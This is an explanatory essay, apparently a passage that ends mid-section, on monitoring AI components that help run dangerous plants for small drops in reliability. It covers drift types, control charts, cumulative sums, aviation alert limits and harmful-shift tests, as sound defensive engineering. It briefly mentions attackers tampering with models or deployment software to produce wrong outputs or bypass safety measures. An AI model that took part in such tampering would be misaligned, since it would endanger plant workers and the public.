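# Monitoring a safety-critical AI system for small drops in integrity: how alarm thresholds are set and when unexplained drift should trigger intervention

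## What is monitored and what counts as a drop

Integrity monitoring means checking a system while it runs to see whether people can still rely on its outputs. Pilots depend on it for satellite navigation, and factories do something similar when they chart the quality of their products. Monitoring is harder when the system is an AI component that helps control something dangerous, because the component can get slightly worse without failing outright, and its operators may have no way of finding out why.

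Components of this sort are already in use. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a guide that the American infrastructure-security agency wrote with eight partner agencies, covers the computers that monitor or control physical systems such as dams, wastewater plants and road traffic. Organisations that run these systems typically use large language models on the business side. The models closer to the machinery are mostly smaller and predictive, and some modern controllers run a pre-trained model locally to balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state.

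### What integrity means

Integrity is the degree to which people can trust a system's outputs to be correct, including the system's ability to warn them in time when the outputs shouldn't be trusted. The definition comes from navigation. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an article in the European Space Agency's satellite positioning encyclopedia, distinguishes integrity from accuracy mainly by the share of errors each one covers. Civil aviation tends to state accuracy as a limit that 95% of position errors must stay below. Integrity requirements cover 99.999% to 99.9999999% of errors, because the rare large ones put lives at risk.

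Navigation engineers judge integrity by the warning as much as by the error. They set a "time to alert", the longest a system may be out of tolerance before it raises the alarm. Under Navipedia's definition, an integrity failure occurs only when the error lasts longer than this and no alarm has sounded. IALA's *Integrity*, an entry in a dictionary of marine navigation aids, defines the word only in terms of timely warning.

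Security engineers use "integrity" in a narrower sense. *Integrity of aeronautical data*, a glossary entry from ANAC, Brazil's civil aviation agency, uses this sense, meaning assurance that data has not been lost or altered since it originated. A component can receive unaltered data and still give worse answers than it did last month, so the navigation sense is the useful one for monitoring small drops.

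Operators of an AI component cannot measure its integrity directly, so they need an integrity score, a measurable proxy such as the share of reference tests the component passes each day. Similarly, a navigation receiver in flight cannot measure its true position error, so it computes a statistical bound on the error, and the system counts as unavailable when that bound exceeds the limit.

### From one test to a decision

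One example is a component that helps control an industrial process. Every day its operators give it 2,000 reference tests, which are cases with a known correct answer, or label. They draw a fresh set from a large pool each day, and one failure does not make another more likely. The component normally fails 0.5% of the tests.

In each test, the component receives a set of sensor readings and returns an output, such as a valve setting. A checking program compares the setting with the label and records a pass or a fail. At the end of the day, it counts the fails and compares the total with the baseline, the record of normal behaviour. If the total, or a statistic calculated from many days' totals, reaches the alarm threshold, the program raises an alarm. A person must then decide whether to intervene. Intervention is any action that changes how the system runs, from restricting its tasks to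 shutting it down.

*Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a review of more than 130 publications, divides drift detection into four stages. The first collects a batch of data, and the second, which is optional, reduces it to the features that matter. The third measures how far the batch differs from earlier data, and the fourth tests whether chance could have produced that difference. Lu, Liu and colleagues call the measurement meaningless for detecting drift without the final test, since it might reflect only noise or an unlucky sample.

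The running example shows why that final test matters. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the component fails an average of 10 of its 2,000 daily tests. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far a day's count strays from the average, is √(2,000 × 0.005 × 0.995), or about 3.2. If the failure rate rises to 0.7%, the average rises to 14 failures a day, 40% more than before.

A count of 14 failures in one day is weak evidence of a drop. At the old rate of 0.5%, 14 or more failures occur about one day in seven, and at the new rate of 0.7%, 14 is the average. A count of exactly 14 is about twice as likely at 0.7% as at 0.5%, so operators who put the chance of a drop at 1% that morning should put it at about 2% that evening. A low count is also weak evidence that there has been no drop, because a component that has slipped to 0.7% will still have 10 failures or fewer about one day in six. An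 alarm has to pool the counts of many days to catch a change this small.

Any threshold involves two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alarm when nothing has changed, and the detection delay is the time between a real change and the alarm. If the operators here set the threshold at 14 failures in a day, a healthy component will trigger a false alarm roughly once a week. Raising the threshold makes false alarms less frequent but lengthens the detection delay. False alarms can also make a plant less safe. CISA lists alarm errors among the safety risks of AI because they cause needless downtime and distract operators, who may then make further mistakes.

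The alarm threshold differs from the safety limit, which is the value beyond which nobody may run the system, whatever the cause. The alarm threshold is based on the spread of the baseline, and the safety limit on the harm that errors could do. A very steady component might therefore drift far outside its normal range but stay well within its safety limit, while a poor one might sit at its baseline every day and be too dangerous to run. CISA wants operators to have both kinds of number. It wants them to establish a known good state or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that they can tell when to restore the system from a backup, and to identify thresholds for defaulting to a non-AI system. This fallback is a simpler and better understood controller or procedure that takes over when operators do not trust the AI.

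In research on data streams, the alarm and the intervention are often a single step. Lu and colleagues describe the Drift Detection Method, one of the most cited algorithms in the field, which starts training a replacement model when the rise in the error rate reaches a "warning level" and switches to the replacement at a higher "drift level", without a human decision. This may be acceptable for a model that sorts email, but CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where an AI component rewrites control logic, CISA recommends adding points at which a human steps in.

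### Inputs, correct answers and the system itself

Drift is a lasting change in a system's inputs, outputs or error rate, as opposed to chance variation around the baseline. It can be gradual or sudden. Foreseeable changes do not count. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) gives the example of seasons, where hotter temperatures in summer than in winter are part of the normal pattern. So if a plant's component does a little worse every August, the baseline should include August. A baseline recorded between January and March will produce a false alarm in the summer.

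A little notation helps in sorting out what can drift. Write x for an input, y for its correct answer and f(x) for the component's output. The error rate is then

error rate = sum over all x of P(x) × P(y ≠ f(x) given x)

where P(x) is how often the input x comes up. There are three places where a change can get in.

The distribution of inputs, P(x), can change while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), a review of attack detection in computer-controlled equipment, uses the usual name for this, virtual drift. Despite the name, it can raise the actual failure rate. Suppose the component fails 0.4% of ordinary cases and 4.4% of start-up cases, and start-ups make up 2.5% of its work. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%. If the plant begins to stop and start more often and start-ups rise to 7.5%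 of the work, the overall rate rises to 0.7%, even though the component is the same and no individual case has become harder.

The relation between inputs and correct answers can change, which the same literature calls real drift. For example, when a valve wears, the correct setting for a given set of readings changes, but the component keeps giving the old one. If this happens in an extra 0.2% of cases, the failure rate is again 0.7%.

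The system itself can also change, so that f becomes a different function. The supplier may install a new version, a memory chip may develop a fault, or somebody may tamper with the model. CISA warns that attackers can manipulate data, models and deployment software to cause incorrect outcomes or bypass safety measures, so a small drop may be deliberate. The standard definitions of drift concern only the data and have no term for f. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021), which covers models that keep learning in use, describes the closest concept, "criterion drift", which arises from the algorithm's own choices and affects learning in the same way as real drift. An update that breaks 0.2% of cases again raises the failure rate to 0.7%.

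Operators can tell these apart to some extent. According to *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (2024), operators can typically detect input drift without labels, by comparing this month's inputs with last month's, but detecting real drift typically requires labels, which are often missing. The choice of tests also matters. If operators replay a frozen set of old cases, the inputs and correct answers cannot change, so a rise in failures points to the component or the test equipment. If they keep refilling the pool with recent cases and newly checked labels, any of the three kinds of change can affect the score, and they cannot tell which one did from the score alone.

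The categories also overlap in practice. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) points out that a change in any one of the probability distributions brings a change in at least one other. This follows from Bayes' theorem, which relates the distributions to each other. For example, more start-ups in the inputs will usually also mean more cases where the correct answer is the start-up setting. An operator may therefore find a real shift in the inputs that is not the reason for the extra failures.

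### Why the cause can stay unknown

An alarm is evidence that something changed, but it does not identify what. With conventional control software, an engineer can trace a wrong output back to a line of logic or a bad sensor. With an opaque system, one whose internal workings its operators cannot read well enough to explain its behaviour, the engineer can trace the output only part of the way. CISA lists this among the risks of AI in plants, saying it makes troubleshooting harder and recovery slower, and considers it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions would be adequate there.

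A small drop makes this harder because the engineer cannot separate the new errors from the old ones. On an average day at the higher rate there are 14 failures, of which 10 would have occurred anyway, and nothing distinguishes the other four. Lu and colleagues treat "drift understanding", which means establishing when, how and where drift occurs, as a separate task from detection. This can narrow the search considerably, for example by showing that the extra failures began in the second week of March and that nearly all are start-up cases, but it does not include establishing why the drift happened. Drift is unexplained when the data show that it is real but nobody has established its cause, and the hard disagreements about intervention concern this case.

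*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-4, found no settled practice on where to set thresholds. The report draws on three online workshops held in April and May 2025, one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 invited outside experts, and a larger one with 157 attendees. Those figures add up to 216, but the report also gives a total of over 250 and puts the number of outside experts at about 200. The team also expanded a literature review from 23 papers to 87, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme.

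Under the question of whether a system continues to work as intended, the report lists "establishing performance baselines and thresholds" as a gap, meaning an area that is under-explored or gets too little attention. Attendees asked whether anyone had established baselines, and said that "deviation thresholds" were needed to trigger corrective action or a review. Elsewhere, an attendee said it was unclear what the plan is once a monitor has found an anomaly. These comments, reconstructed from notes, record what practitioners felt they lacked, but don't show how many operators run without thresholds. The report also concentrates on generative AI, so it applies only indirectly to an industrial controller. Still, the attendees monitor AI systems professionally and probably would not have raised the question if there were a standard answer.

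There are four main views on when to intervene.

- Operators should act on any departure from normal variation, because a process that has left its normal range has a cause worth finding.
- Operators should act when the risk exceeds what they have agreed to tolerate, and a change that leaves the risk below that level is no reason to stop.
- Operators should act when the expected cost of carrying on is greater than the expected cost of intervening.
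- Operators should act whenever a change is unexplained, however small it is, because they cannot say how far a change they do not understand will go.

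## Investigating every departure from the normal range

The oldest of the four views comes from telephone factories. Around 1920 Western Electric, which made equipment for the Bell system, learned that adjusting a machine after every deviation from average could make the product more variable. But some deviations did mean that something had broken, and the company asked Walter Shewhart, a physicist on its staff, to distinguish these from ordinary variation. He developed the control chart in 1924 to do this, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (2008). W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who edited Shewhart's later lectures, taught the method in Japan in 1950, and the same entry credits Deming's teaching there with starting the country's rise in industrial quality.

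Shewhart and Deming advised operators to leave a process alone while it stays within its normal range, and to look for the cause as soon as it leaves that range, even if nobody has been harmed and the product is still good enough to sell.

### Why a small departure is worth a search

The argument for investigating every departure is mainly about prediction. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, Shewhart (1931) called a process controlled when past experience lets people predict, within limits, how it will vary in future. Results from a controlled process still vary because many small influences, which Shewhart called chance causes, push each one up or down. As long as that set of causes stays the same, next month's results will fall in the same range as last month's. An assignable cause is one from outside that set, such as a bad batch of material.

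For the component with 2,000 daily tests, a year of counts scattered steadily around 10 failures is a good reason to expect about 10 tomorrow. Once the average has moved to 14, those counts no longer support a forecast. Operators know the failure rate was 0.7% last week, but they don't know whether it will stay there or rise to 2%. It would stay at 0.7% if a one-off software update caused the change, but keep rising if a valve were wearing out. The small harm so far is therefore weak reassurance, because operators had reason to expect it to stay small only while the process was stable. This seems to me the best argument for the view, and it applies more strongly to a dangerous plant than to a telephone factory.

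Investigating every departure also makes sense only if the search succeeds often enough to be worthwhile. Shewhart postulated that people can find and remove assignable causes, and said that statistical theory could not prove this. He offered results from the telephone plant as evidence. His colleagues followed about 30 typical items, made in the millions each year. In 1923–24 the items scored 68% on his measure of control, and 1.4% of the product was defective. Engineers then traced the causes behind the months that fell outside the limits. By late 1926 the control score had risen to 84% and defects had fallen to 0.8%.

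That is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, so other improvements in the factories may account for part of the gain. Shewhart noted a different weakness. The comparison shows that there are causes to find when results fall outside the limits, but not that searching is a waste when they fall inside. For evidence of that, he turned to work on a cheap new insulating material. Researchers took 204 measurements of its electrical resistance, averaged them in groups of four, and found several averages outside the limits. They found several causes and removed them. The next series stayed inside the limits, and considerably more work found no other causes.

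### The three-deviation limit

To draw the chart, operators plot each result in time order and add lines three standard deviations above and below the average. For a proportion of failures p in samples of n, the lines sit at

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

One of Shewhart's examples is similar to the running example. Inspectors checked an average of 483 pieces of one type of apparatus each month for a year and found 1.09% defective overall, which puts the upper line at 2.5%. Ten months fell below that line, but May (3.0%) and October (2.8%) were above it. Engineers later discovered at least some of the causes.

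Shewhart gave an economic reason for setting the limits at three standard deviations. If a healthy process stays inside the limits with probability P, inspectors who check N samples will search for a nonexistent problem about (1 − P) × N times. Wider limits reduce these wasted searches but miss more real problems, so some limit between the extremes costs least. He did not think anyone could calculate it exactly, since it differs between products and nobody knows the distribution of results well enough. Chebyshev's theorem guarantees that at least eight in nine results fall within three standard deviations whatever the distribution (for most processes it is far more), and experience suggested that three was about right. When British engineers adopted the chart in 1935, they preferred to fix the chance of a false alarm at one in a thousand on each side. Shewhart kept to three standard deviations,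 partly because that rule does not require assuming a particular distribution.

Shewhart's limit of three standard deviations suited the costs of making telephone parts. His reasoning supports a tighter limit where a missed fault can injure people and a search for the cause takes an engineer only a day.

In the running example, the upper line is at 10 + 3 × 3.15, or about 19.5, so 20 failures in a day raise the alarm. A healthy component reaches 20 on 0.34% of days, so a false alarm occurs every 297 days on average. This is the chart's average run length, the mean number of measurements before an alarm. When each day is judged separately, it equals 1 divided by the daily chance of an alarm.

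The usual textbook figure is longer. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a page from a software vendor, gives an average of 370 measurements between false alarms for data that follow the bell curve, counting both limits. The upper limit alone would give a false alarm only every 741 days on average. Failure counts are skewed because they can't go below zero but can run high. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, a long upper tail causes more false alarms above the upper limit than the bell curve predicts.

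The lower line, at about 0.5, also helps operators detect a broken checking program. Only a day with no failures would fall below it, and a healthy component should have such a day about once in 60 years, so a fault in the checking program is the most likely explanation.

The basic chart can be slow to detect a change. At the new rate of 0.7%, 20 or more failures occur on about 7.6% of days, so the chart takes about 13 days on average to catch the change, and more than a month in roughly one case in ten. This delay occurs because the chart tests each day's count separately. Counts of 15, 17 and 16 on successive days don't trigger an alarm, since each is unremarkable by itself. Shewhart recognized this problem and in 1941 recommended that people also look for runs, such as seven results in a row above the average.

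### Adding up the evidence

E. S. Page proposed a more thorough remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum, often shortened to CUSUM. Operators pick the change they most want to catch and set a reference value halfway between the old average and the new one. Each day they add the excess over the reference value to a running total, and they never let the total fall below zero:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + failures today − 12)

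An alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold h. The reference value, 12, is halfway between the two rates, 10 and 14. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lectures, traces this halfway rule to a test that compares how probable the data are under each rate. For these counts the exact comparison gives a reference value of 11.9, so rounding to 12 makes little difference.

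Without the reset to zero, good results in spring would build up a large negative total, and a real drop in June would go unnoticed until it had cancelled that total.

This table shows a week in which the failure rate has just risen to 0.7%, with h set at 12. The last column is for a different chart, explained below.

| Day | Failures | Cumulative sum | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 10.2 |
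| 2 | 15 | 3 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 13 | 4 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 17 | 6 | 12.2 |
| 6 | 14 | 8 | 12.6 |
| 7 | 18 | 14 | 13.7 |

On day 1 the count is one below the reference value, so the sum stays at zero. Day 2 adds 3 and day 3 adds 1. The good result on day 4 subtracts 3, which leaves the sum at 1. By day 7 the sum has passed 12 and the alarm sounds, although no single day came near 20. The sum was last at zero on day 1, which suggests that the trouble began around then, so investigators can start there.

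How should operators choose h? The statistician David Siegmund worked out an approximation that Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, set out and checked. Let m be the average daily step of the sum before any reset, and s the standard deviation of that step. Then

a = m × h/s² + 1.166 × m/s

average run length ≈ (s²/2m²) × (e^(−2a) + 2a − 1)

The 1.166 allows for the sum jumping past a boundary instead of landing on it. Chen and colleagues found that the formula very closely matched simulations. For instance, on a chart with a false alarm every 200 measurements, the formula gave a delay of 7.34 measurements for a shift of one standard deviation, and the simulation gave 7.31.

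When the component is healthy, m is −2 and s is 3.15. With h at 10, the formula gives one false alarm every 296 days, almost the same rate as the three-deviation chart. After the rise, m is +2, s is 3.73, and the delay is about five and a half days.

This estimate is slightly too optimistic because the formula assumes a bell curve and the counts are skewed. Under the exact distribution of the counts, a threshold of 10 would produce a false alarm roughly every 170 days. Raising the threshold to 12 increases the interval to about 345 days and the average delay to 6.4 days. At that threshold, the cumulative sum catches the drop in about half the time the three-deviation chart takes, with slightly fewer false alarms. Operators who use the standard formula to set h when failures are rare should expect more false alarms than they planned for.

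The cumulative sum's advantage depends on the size of the change. JMP's *Interpret a Two-Sided CUSUM Chart*, a software manual, cites a 1976 result by Lucas that a cumulative sum detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as Shewhart's chart. For the rise from 10 to 14 failures a day, which is 1.27 standard deviations, it is only twice as fast. There is good reason to run both charts, because Shewhart's is faster for a large jump. If failures rose suddenly to 30 a day, the three-deviation chart would catch the change on the first day 98% of the time, compared with 89% for a cumulative sum starting from zero.

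S. W. Roberts suggested another chart with a memory in 1959, the exponentially weighted moving average:

Z(today) = λ × failures today + (1 − λ) × Z(yesterday)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and Z starts at the baseline average. With λ at 0.2, today's count has a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16% and the day before's 12.8%, so old results fade gradually. A smaller λ gives older results more weight and is better for detecting smaller changes. With λ at 1, only today's count matters, and the chart is the same as Shewhart's. Z varies much less than the daily counts. Its standard deviation settles at σ × √(λ/(2 − λ)), or 1.05 in the running example, where σ is the standard deviation of the daily counts. An upper limit three of Z's standard deviations above the average is 13.2. In the table above, Z crosses this limit on day 7, the same day the cumulative sum crosses its own limit.

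That is only one week, but in general the cumulative sum and moving average charts perform similarly, and the choice is mostly a matter of taste. A moving average is easier to explain to a plant manager because it is in the same units as the score. Both are commonly used in industry, and ISO's *Control charts* series covers each in a separate part.

### What the optimality proofs promise

Any rule can be made to detect changes faster by letting it raise more false alarms, so a fair comparison of the cumulative sum with other rules has to limit how often false alarms occur. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, compared only rules whose average run length on a healthy process is at least some fixed number. He judged each rule by its average delay when the change comes at the worst possible moment, after the most misleading possible data. He showed that, as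 the permitted interval between false alarms grows very long, no rule can do appreciably better than Page's cumulative sum. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, showed that Page's rule is exactly the best under the same criterion at any false alarm rate.

Lorden's result also says roughly what the delay must be:

delay ≈ ln(average run length)/D

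D is the average evidence, on a logarithmic scale, from one measurement taken after the change. In the running example, D is about 0.71 a day. Since e^0.71 is close to 2, a typical day at the higher rate roughly doubles the odds that there has been a drop. Limiting false alarms to one in 297 days requires about eight doublings, so detecting a drop takes about eight days.

The formula becomes accurate only for very long intervals, and 297 days is not long enough, so the 6.4-day delay of the cumulative sum with h at 12 does not contradict it. At ordinary false alarm rates, the formula is a rough guide to the delay, although people sometimes quote it as a hard floor.

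The assumptions matter more. *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2013), a review of the field, describes four versions of the problem, including Bayesian ones that assign a probability to when the change will come. All the results it covers assume that the distributions before and after the change are known. *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* notes that Moustakides's proof also assumes the measurements are independent and identically distributed on each side of the change. An operator watching for unexplained drift has a decent estimate of the distribution before the change but doesn't know what it will be afterward. If the failure rate rises to 0.6% instead of 0.7%, the average count is exactly 12, so the sum no longer climbs on average, and the chart is no longer the best one for detecting the change.

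Newer methods relax part of this requirement. *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) replaces the known distributions with a classifier trained on past data. The classifier's output on each new case is used to place an imaginary bet against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, and the alarm sounds when the accumulated winnings are large enough. Operators don't need a formula for normal behaviour, but the classifier still needs past examples of abnormal behaviour, which don't exist for a fault nobody has seen before.

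### Catching fabricated text as it appears

Itkin's *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (June 2026) applied these methods to detecting hallucinations, passages in which a language model makes something up. If the text is streaming to a reader, it matters how many tokens (words or pieces of words) get through between the start of the hallucination and the alarm. Researchers normally grade such detectors on how well they classify tokens overall, which does not measure this delay.

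Itkin used 2,700 generated texts in which human annotators had marked the hallucinations. Of these, 943 contained at least one hallucination and 1,757 contained none. Each token came with 33 measurements, including the probabilities that the generating model had assigned. A neural network that reads the text in order converted these measurements into a running score, and a cumulative sum added up the scores. Itkin tuned every detector to raise an average of one false alarm per 100 clean tokens so that their delays could be compared.

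| Detector | Average delay when it catches the onset (tokens) | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Simple linear score, no memory | 30.8 | 31% |
| More flexible score, no memory | 17.9 | 40% |
| Neural network, no explicit sum | 13.4 | 30% |
| Neural network with cumulative sum | 11.5 | 24% |

The sum gives the shortest delay, but most of the improvement comes from the more flexible score. Itkin attributes 12.9 of the 19.3 tokens saved to that score and 4.5 to accumulation, with the remainder within noise. A cumulative sum that assumed a bell curve for the 33 measurements had a delay of about 41 tokens, which was worse than the simple linear score. If these results carry over to a plant, operators have more to gain from better tests than from a better chart, and a chart based on wrong assumptions about normal behaviour can be worse than a crude one.

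The delays also make the detectors look faster than they are, because they leave out every onset that a detector missed. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting the rest of the text, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. A typical fabricated passage here lasts about 11 tokens, so even when a detector catches one, the passage has often ended by the time the alarm sounds. The detectors were also allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens. The texts average about 120 tokens, so that rate would interrupt most clean answers, and lowering it to one that people would tolerate would make the delays longer.

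Itkin uses Lorden's formula to put the theoretical minimum at about 1.3 tokens. I would not rely on that number, since the formula is rough at an interval as short as 100, and Itkin himself asks readers to treat it as an order of magnitude. The study also uses only one collection of texts and, for its main figures, one trained network. Still, it is a fair test of the old charts on a modern system, and its result is discouraging.

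### Does a detectable change matter?

The main objection to this view is that a change can be real and detectable but unimportant. Suppose the plant gives its component 200,000 tests a day instead of 2,000. Chance variation in the failure rate shrinks to a tenth of what it was, and a cumulative sum designed in the same way will detect a rise from 0.50% to 0.52% in about the same six days. The plant is no more dangerous than before, but a rule that requires action on every departure from the normal range now requires it for changes a tenth the size. On this objection, the threshold should depend on how much harm a change could do, not on how many tests the plant runs.

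Shewhart would reply that the alarm calls for a search rather than a shutdown. An engineer reruns the failed tests, checks the test equipment, asks the supplier about updates and looks at which cases are failing. If that takes two days, the chart with h at 12 wastes about two days a year on false alarms, which is very little compared with the losses from stopping a plant or missing a valve that is about to fail. The search can also show that the change is harmless, which gives the operators a reason to ignore it.

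I think this reply works for a single chart when people can find the cause. It is weaker when a plant runs hundreds of charts, because the false alarms add up, and weaker still when the system is opaque. Shewhart's engineers could take the apparatus apart, and doing so made him confident that causes could be found. Engineers investigating a neural network may still have no cause after a month, and the chart doesn't help them decide whether to keep the component running in the meantime.

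## Acting when tolerable risk is exceeded

Operators who can't find the cause of a drop can still work out how much harm it could do. On the second view, they should use that harm to decide whether to intervene. People agree in advance how much risk they will accept, work back to the error rate that would produce it, and act when the component exceeds that rate. They keep the component running while it stays below that rate, whether or not anyone can explain the change.

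### Working back from an accident

Suppose the component in the running example makes 1,100 control decisions a day. The plant's other safeguards, such as relief valves, stop all but one in 4 million wrong settings from causing an accident. The operators and their regulator have agreed to accept one such accident in 1,000 years. They can therefore accept 4,000 wrong settings a year, or about 11 a day, which sets the safety limit for the failure rate at 1% of decisions.

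The accident would happen about once in 2,000 years at the component's normal failure rate of 0.5%, and about once in 1,400 years at 0.7%. The plant is still safer than required after this 40% increase in the failure rate.

A limit calculated this way does not tighten when the plant runs more tests, so it avoids the main objection to control charts. Extra tests only show more precisely how far below the limit the component is. Operators of an opaque system can also use the limit on the day of the alarm, because they can compare 0.7% with 1% without knowing where the 0.7% came from.

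### Alert limits for aircraft

Satellite navigation has the most developed version of this approach. EGNOS is a European system that improves GPS for aircraft. Its ground stations receive GPS signals, compute corrections and error bounds, and send them to aircraft through geostationary satellites. The *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) Service Definition Document* (2023), from the EU's space agency, EUSPA, defines four quantities.

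- The alert limit is the largest position error that the system may have without issuing an alert.
- The time to alert is, as before, the longest permitted delay before the alert.
- The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and the user gets no warning within the time to alert.
- The protection level is a bound on the position error, which the receiver calculates and which the true error should almost never exceed.

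The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the values for each type of operation. The European Union's *Safety of Life for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) lists them, including these:

| Operation | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Time to alert | Accepted integrity risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean crossing | 7.4 km | none | 5 minutes | 1 in 10 million per hour |
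| Non-precision approach | 556 m | none | 10 seconds | 1 in 10 million per hour |
| Approach with vertical guidance (APV-I) | 40 m | 50 m | 10 seconds | 2 in 10 million per approach |
| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 10 to 35 m | 6 seconds | 2 in 10 million per approach |

An error of 500 metres is harmless over the Atlantic but far outside the limit on an APV-I approach. The limits depend on what the aircraft is doing, not on how much the signal normally varies. According to the *EGNOS Annual Performance Report 2025* (2026) from ESSP, which runs the service, 95% of horizontal errors in the open version of EGNOS stayed within 1.0 metre. If that figure doubled, a control chart would soon show it, but a pilot with a 40-metre limit would still have no reason to abandon the approach.

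In flight, the receiver compares the protection level with the alert limit, which is 50 metres vertically for an APV-I approach. EUSPA describes the protection level as a conservative estimate that assumes a bell curve, typically at a confidence level of 1 in 10 million. On a bell curve, errors beyond 5.33 standard deviations have that probability, so if the vertical error has a standard deviation of 6 metres, the protection level is 32 metres and the approach can go ahead. If disturbances in the upper atmosphere raise the standard deviation to 10 metres, the protection level rises to 53 metres and the receiver declares the service unavailable. The aircraft loses the service because nobody can rule out a dangerous error, even though the actual error at that moment might be one metre.

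This caution recently interrupted an EGNOS service. The current peak in solar activity was stronger than predicted and disturbed the ionosphere, the charged layer of the atmosphere that delays satellite signals. ESSP reports that the most demanding approach service was suspended above 60° north between November 2024 and February 2025 and was not fully restored until 3 July. EGNOS had no integrity events in 2025, meaning that the error never reached the protection level without a timely alert.

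A year without a failure is weak evidence that the risk is tolerable. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 2 in 10 million per approach would take about 15 million independent approaches without a failure. At 150 seconds each, one receiver running continuously would need 71 years. Engineers can't verify limits this strict by counting failures, so they rely on models of how errors arise. That works for satellite clocks and the atmosphere, which people have studied for decades, but nobody has a comparable model of how a neural network fails.

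### The smallest error a monitor can be relied on to catch

A monitor's readings contain noise, so an alarm threshold has to leave room for it. Suppose that readings are scattered around zero when there is no fault, with a standard deviation of s, and that the noise follows a bell curve. Engineers want at most one false alert in 100,000 readings. A bell curve has that share of its area beyond 4.42 standard deviations, counting both sides, so the threshold is

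T = 4.42s

The GPS standard also uses this multiple. *M.C. for Am. to CAR ANS Part 6* (2019), a national version of ICAO's rules, limits the probability that a satellite's range error exceeds 4.42 times the accuracy bound that the satellite broadcasts without an alert reaching the receiver within 10 seconds. That probability may not exceed 1 in 100,000 per hour.

Now suppose that a fault adds a constant error b to every reading. The readings scatter around b, and the monitor misses the fault whenever noise pulls a reading back below T. Engineers want this to happen at most once in 1,000 readings. A bell curve has one thousandth of its area more than 3.09 standard deviations below the average, so b must lie at least that far above the threshold:

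b = 4.42s + 3.09s ≈ 7.5s

This is the minimum detectable error. A single reading misses a fault exactly at the threshold of 4.42 standard deviations half the time. It detects an error of 6 standard deviations about 94% of the time and one of 7.5 standard deviations 99.9% of the time.

The alert limit therefore has to be at least 7.5 times s, or the monitor cannot protect it. For a vertical limit of 50 metres, s can be at most 6.7 metres. If the monitor is noisier than that, engineters can average several independent readings, which divides s by the square root of the number of readings. Averaging takes time, though, and the time to alert is short. Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS* describes how EGNOS divides its six-second time to alert into 5.2 seconds for the system and 0.8 seconds for the user's display.

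By the same calculation, one day's tests at the plant are too few to enforce its safety limit of 1%. That limit corresponds to 20 failures in 2,000 tests, ten more than normal. With the multiples above, and allowing for the greater noise at higher failure rates, one day's tests reliably catch only a rate above about 2.2%, more than twice the limit. To protect a limit of 1%, the operators have to pool about eight days of tests or run 16,000 tests a day. Any tolerance they agree on protects people only if the monitor can detect a breach of it in time.

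### Testing for harmful drift

Researchers in machine learning came to a similar idea because their drift detectors were raising too many alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, objected to methods that recommend retraining whenever the data stop looking like the training data. Such changes are constant, many do no damage, and each unnecessary alarm causes delay and expense. They proposed a test that responds only to harmful changes:

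1. Operators choose a loss, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and a tolerance ε, the increase in average loss that they will accept.
2. Before deployment, they score the model on a labelled sample and calculate an upper confidence bound U on its original error rate.
3. In use, they score each case when its label arrives and update a lower confidence bound L on the current error rate.
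4. They raise an alarm when L > U + ε.

Using both bounds makes an alarm less likely. The original error is probably lower than U and the current error is probably higher than L, so when L exceeds U by more than the tolerance, ε, the error has very likely risen by a harmful amount. The operators divide the permitted chance of a false alarm, δ, between the two bounds. If they already have a safety limit, they can use it in place of U + ε.

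Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on image classifiers. They trained one network on clean handwritten digits, then gave it digits that were blurred, shifted or overlaid with zigzag lines, with an alarm set for a 10% rise in error. Over 50 runs, only the shifted digits were consistently harmful, although they arguably looked the least damaged to people. In a second experiment, a model returned a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the researchers added three levels of fog. With a tolerance of five percentage points for how often the set missed the right label, only the thickest fog was consistently harmful.

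In these results, obvious changes in the inputs did little damage and a change that looked trivial did a lot, so the size of a drift in the inputs is a poor guide to its harm. However, the tolerances are much too loose for a dangerous plant. In a simulation with 1,000 labelled cases from before deployment, the uncertainty about the original error was about 2.5 percentage points, five times the plant's entire margin of 0.5 points. The plant would therefore need a much larger sample to establish its baseline.

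### Why checking often does no harm

An ordinary confidence bound is valid for one look at a sample whose size was fixed in advance. Operators who recalculate it every day risk a new error each time. Podkopaev and Ramdas showed this in simulations, using a bound that should fail 10% of the time. It failed at that rate when they checked it once, but when they checked it continuously up to 1,000 observations, the share of failures soon passed 10%. Standard corrections for repeated checks restore the guarantee but make the test much less sensitive.

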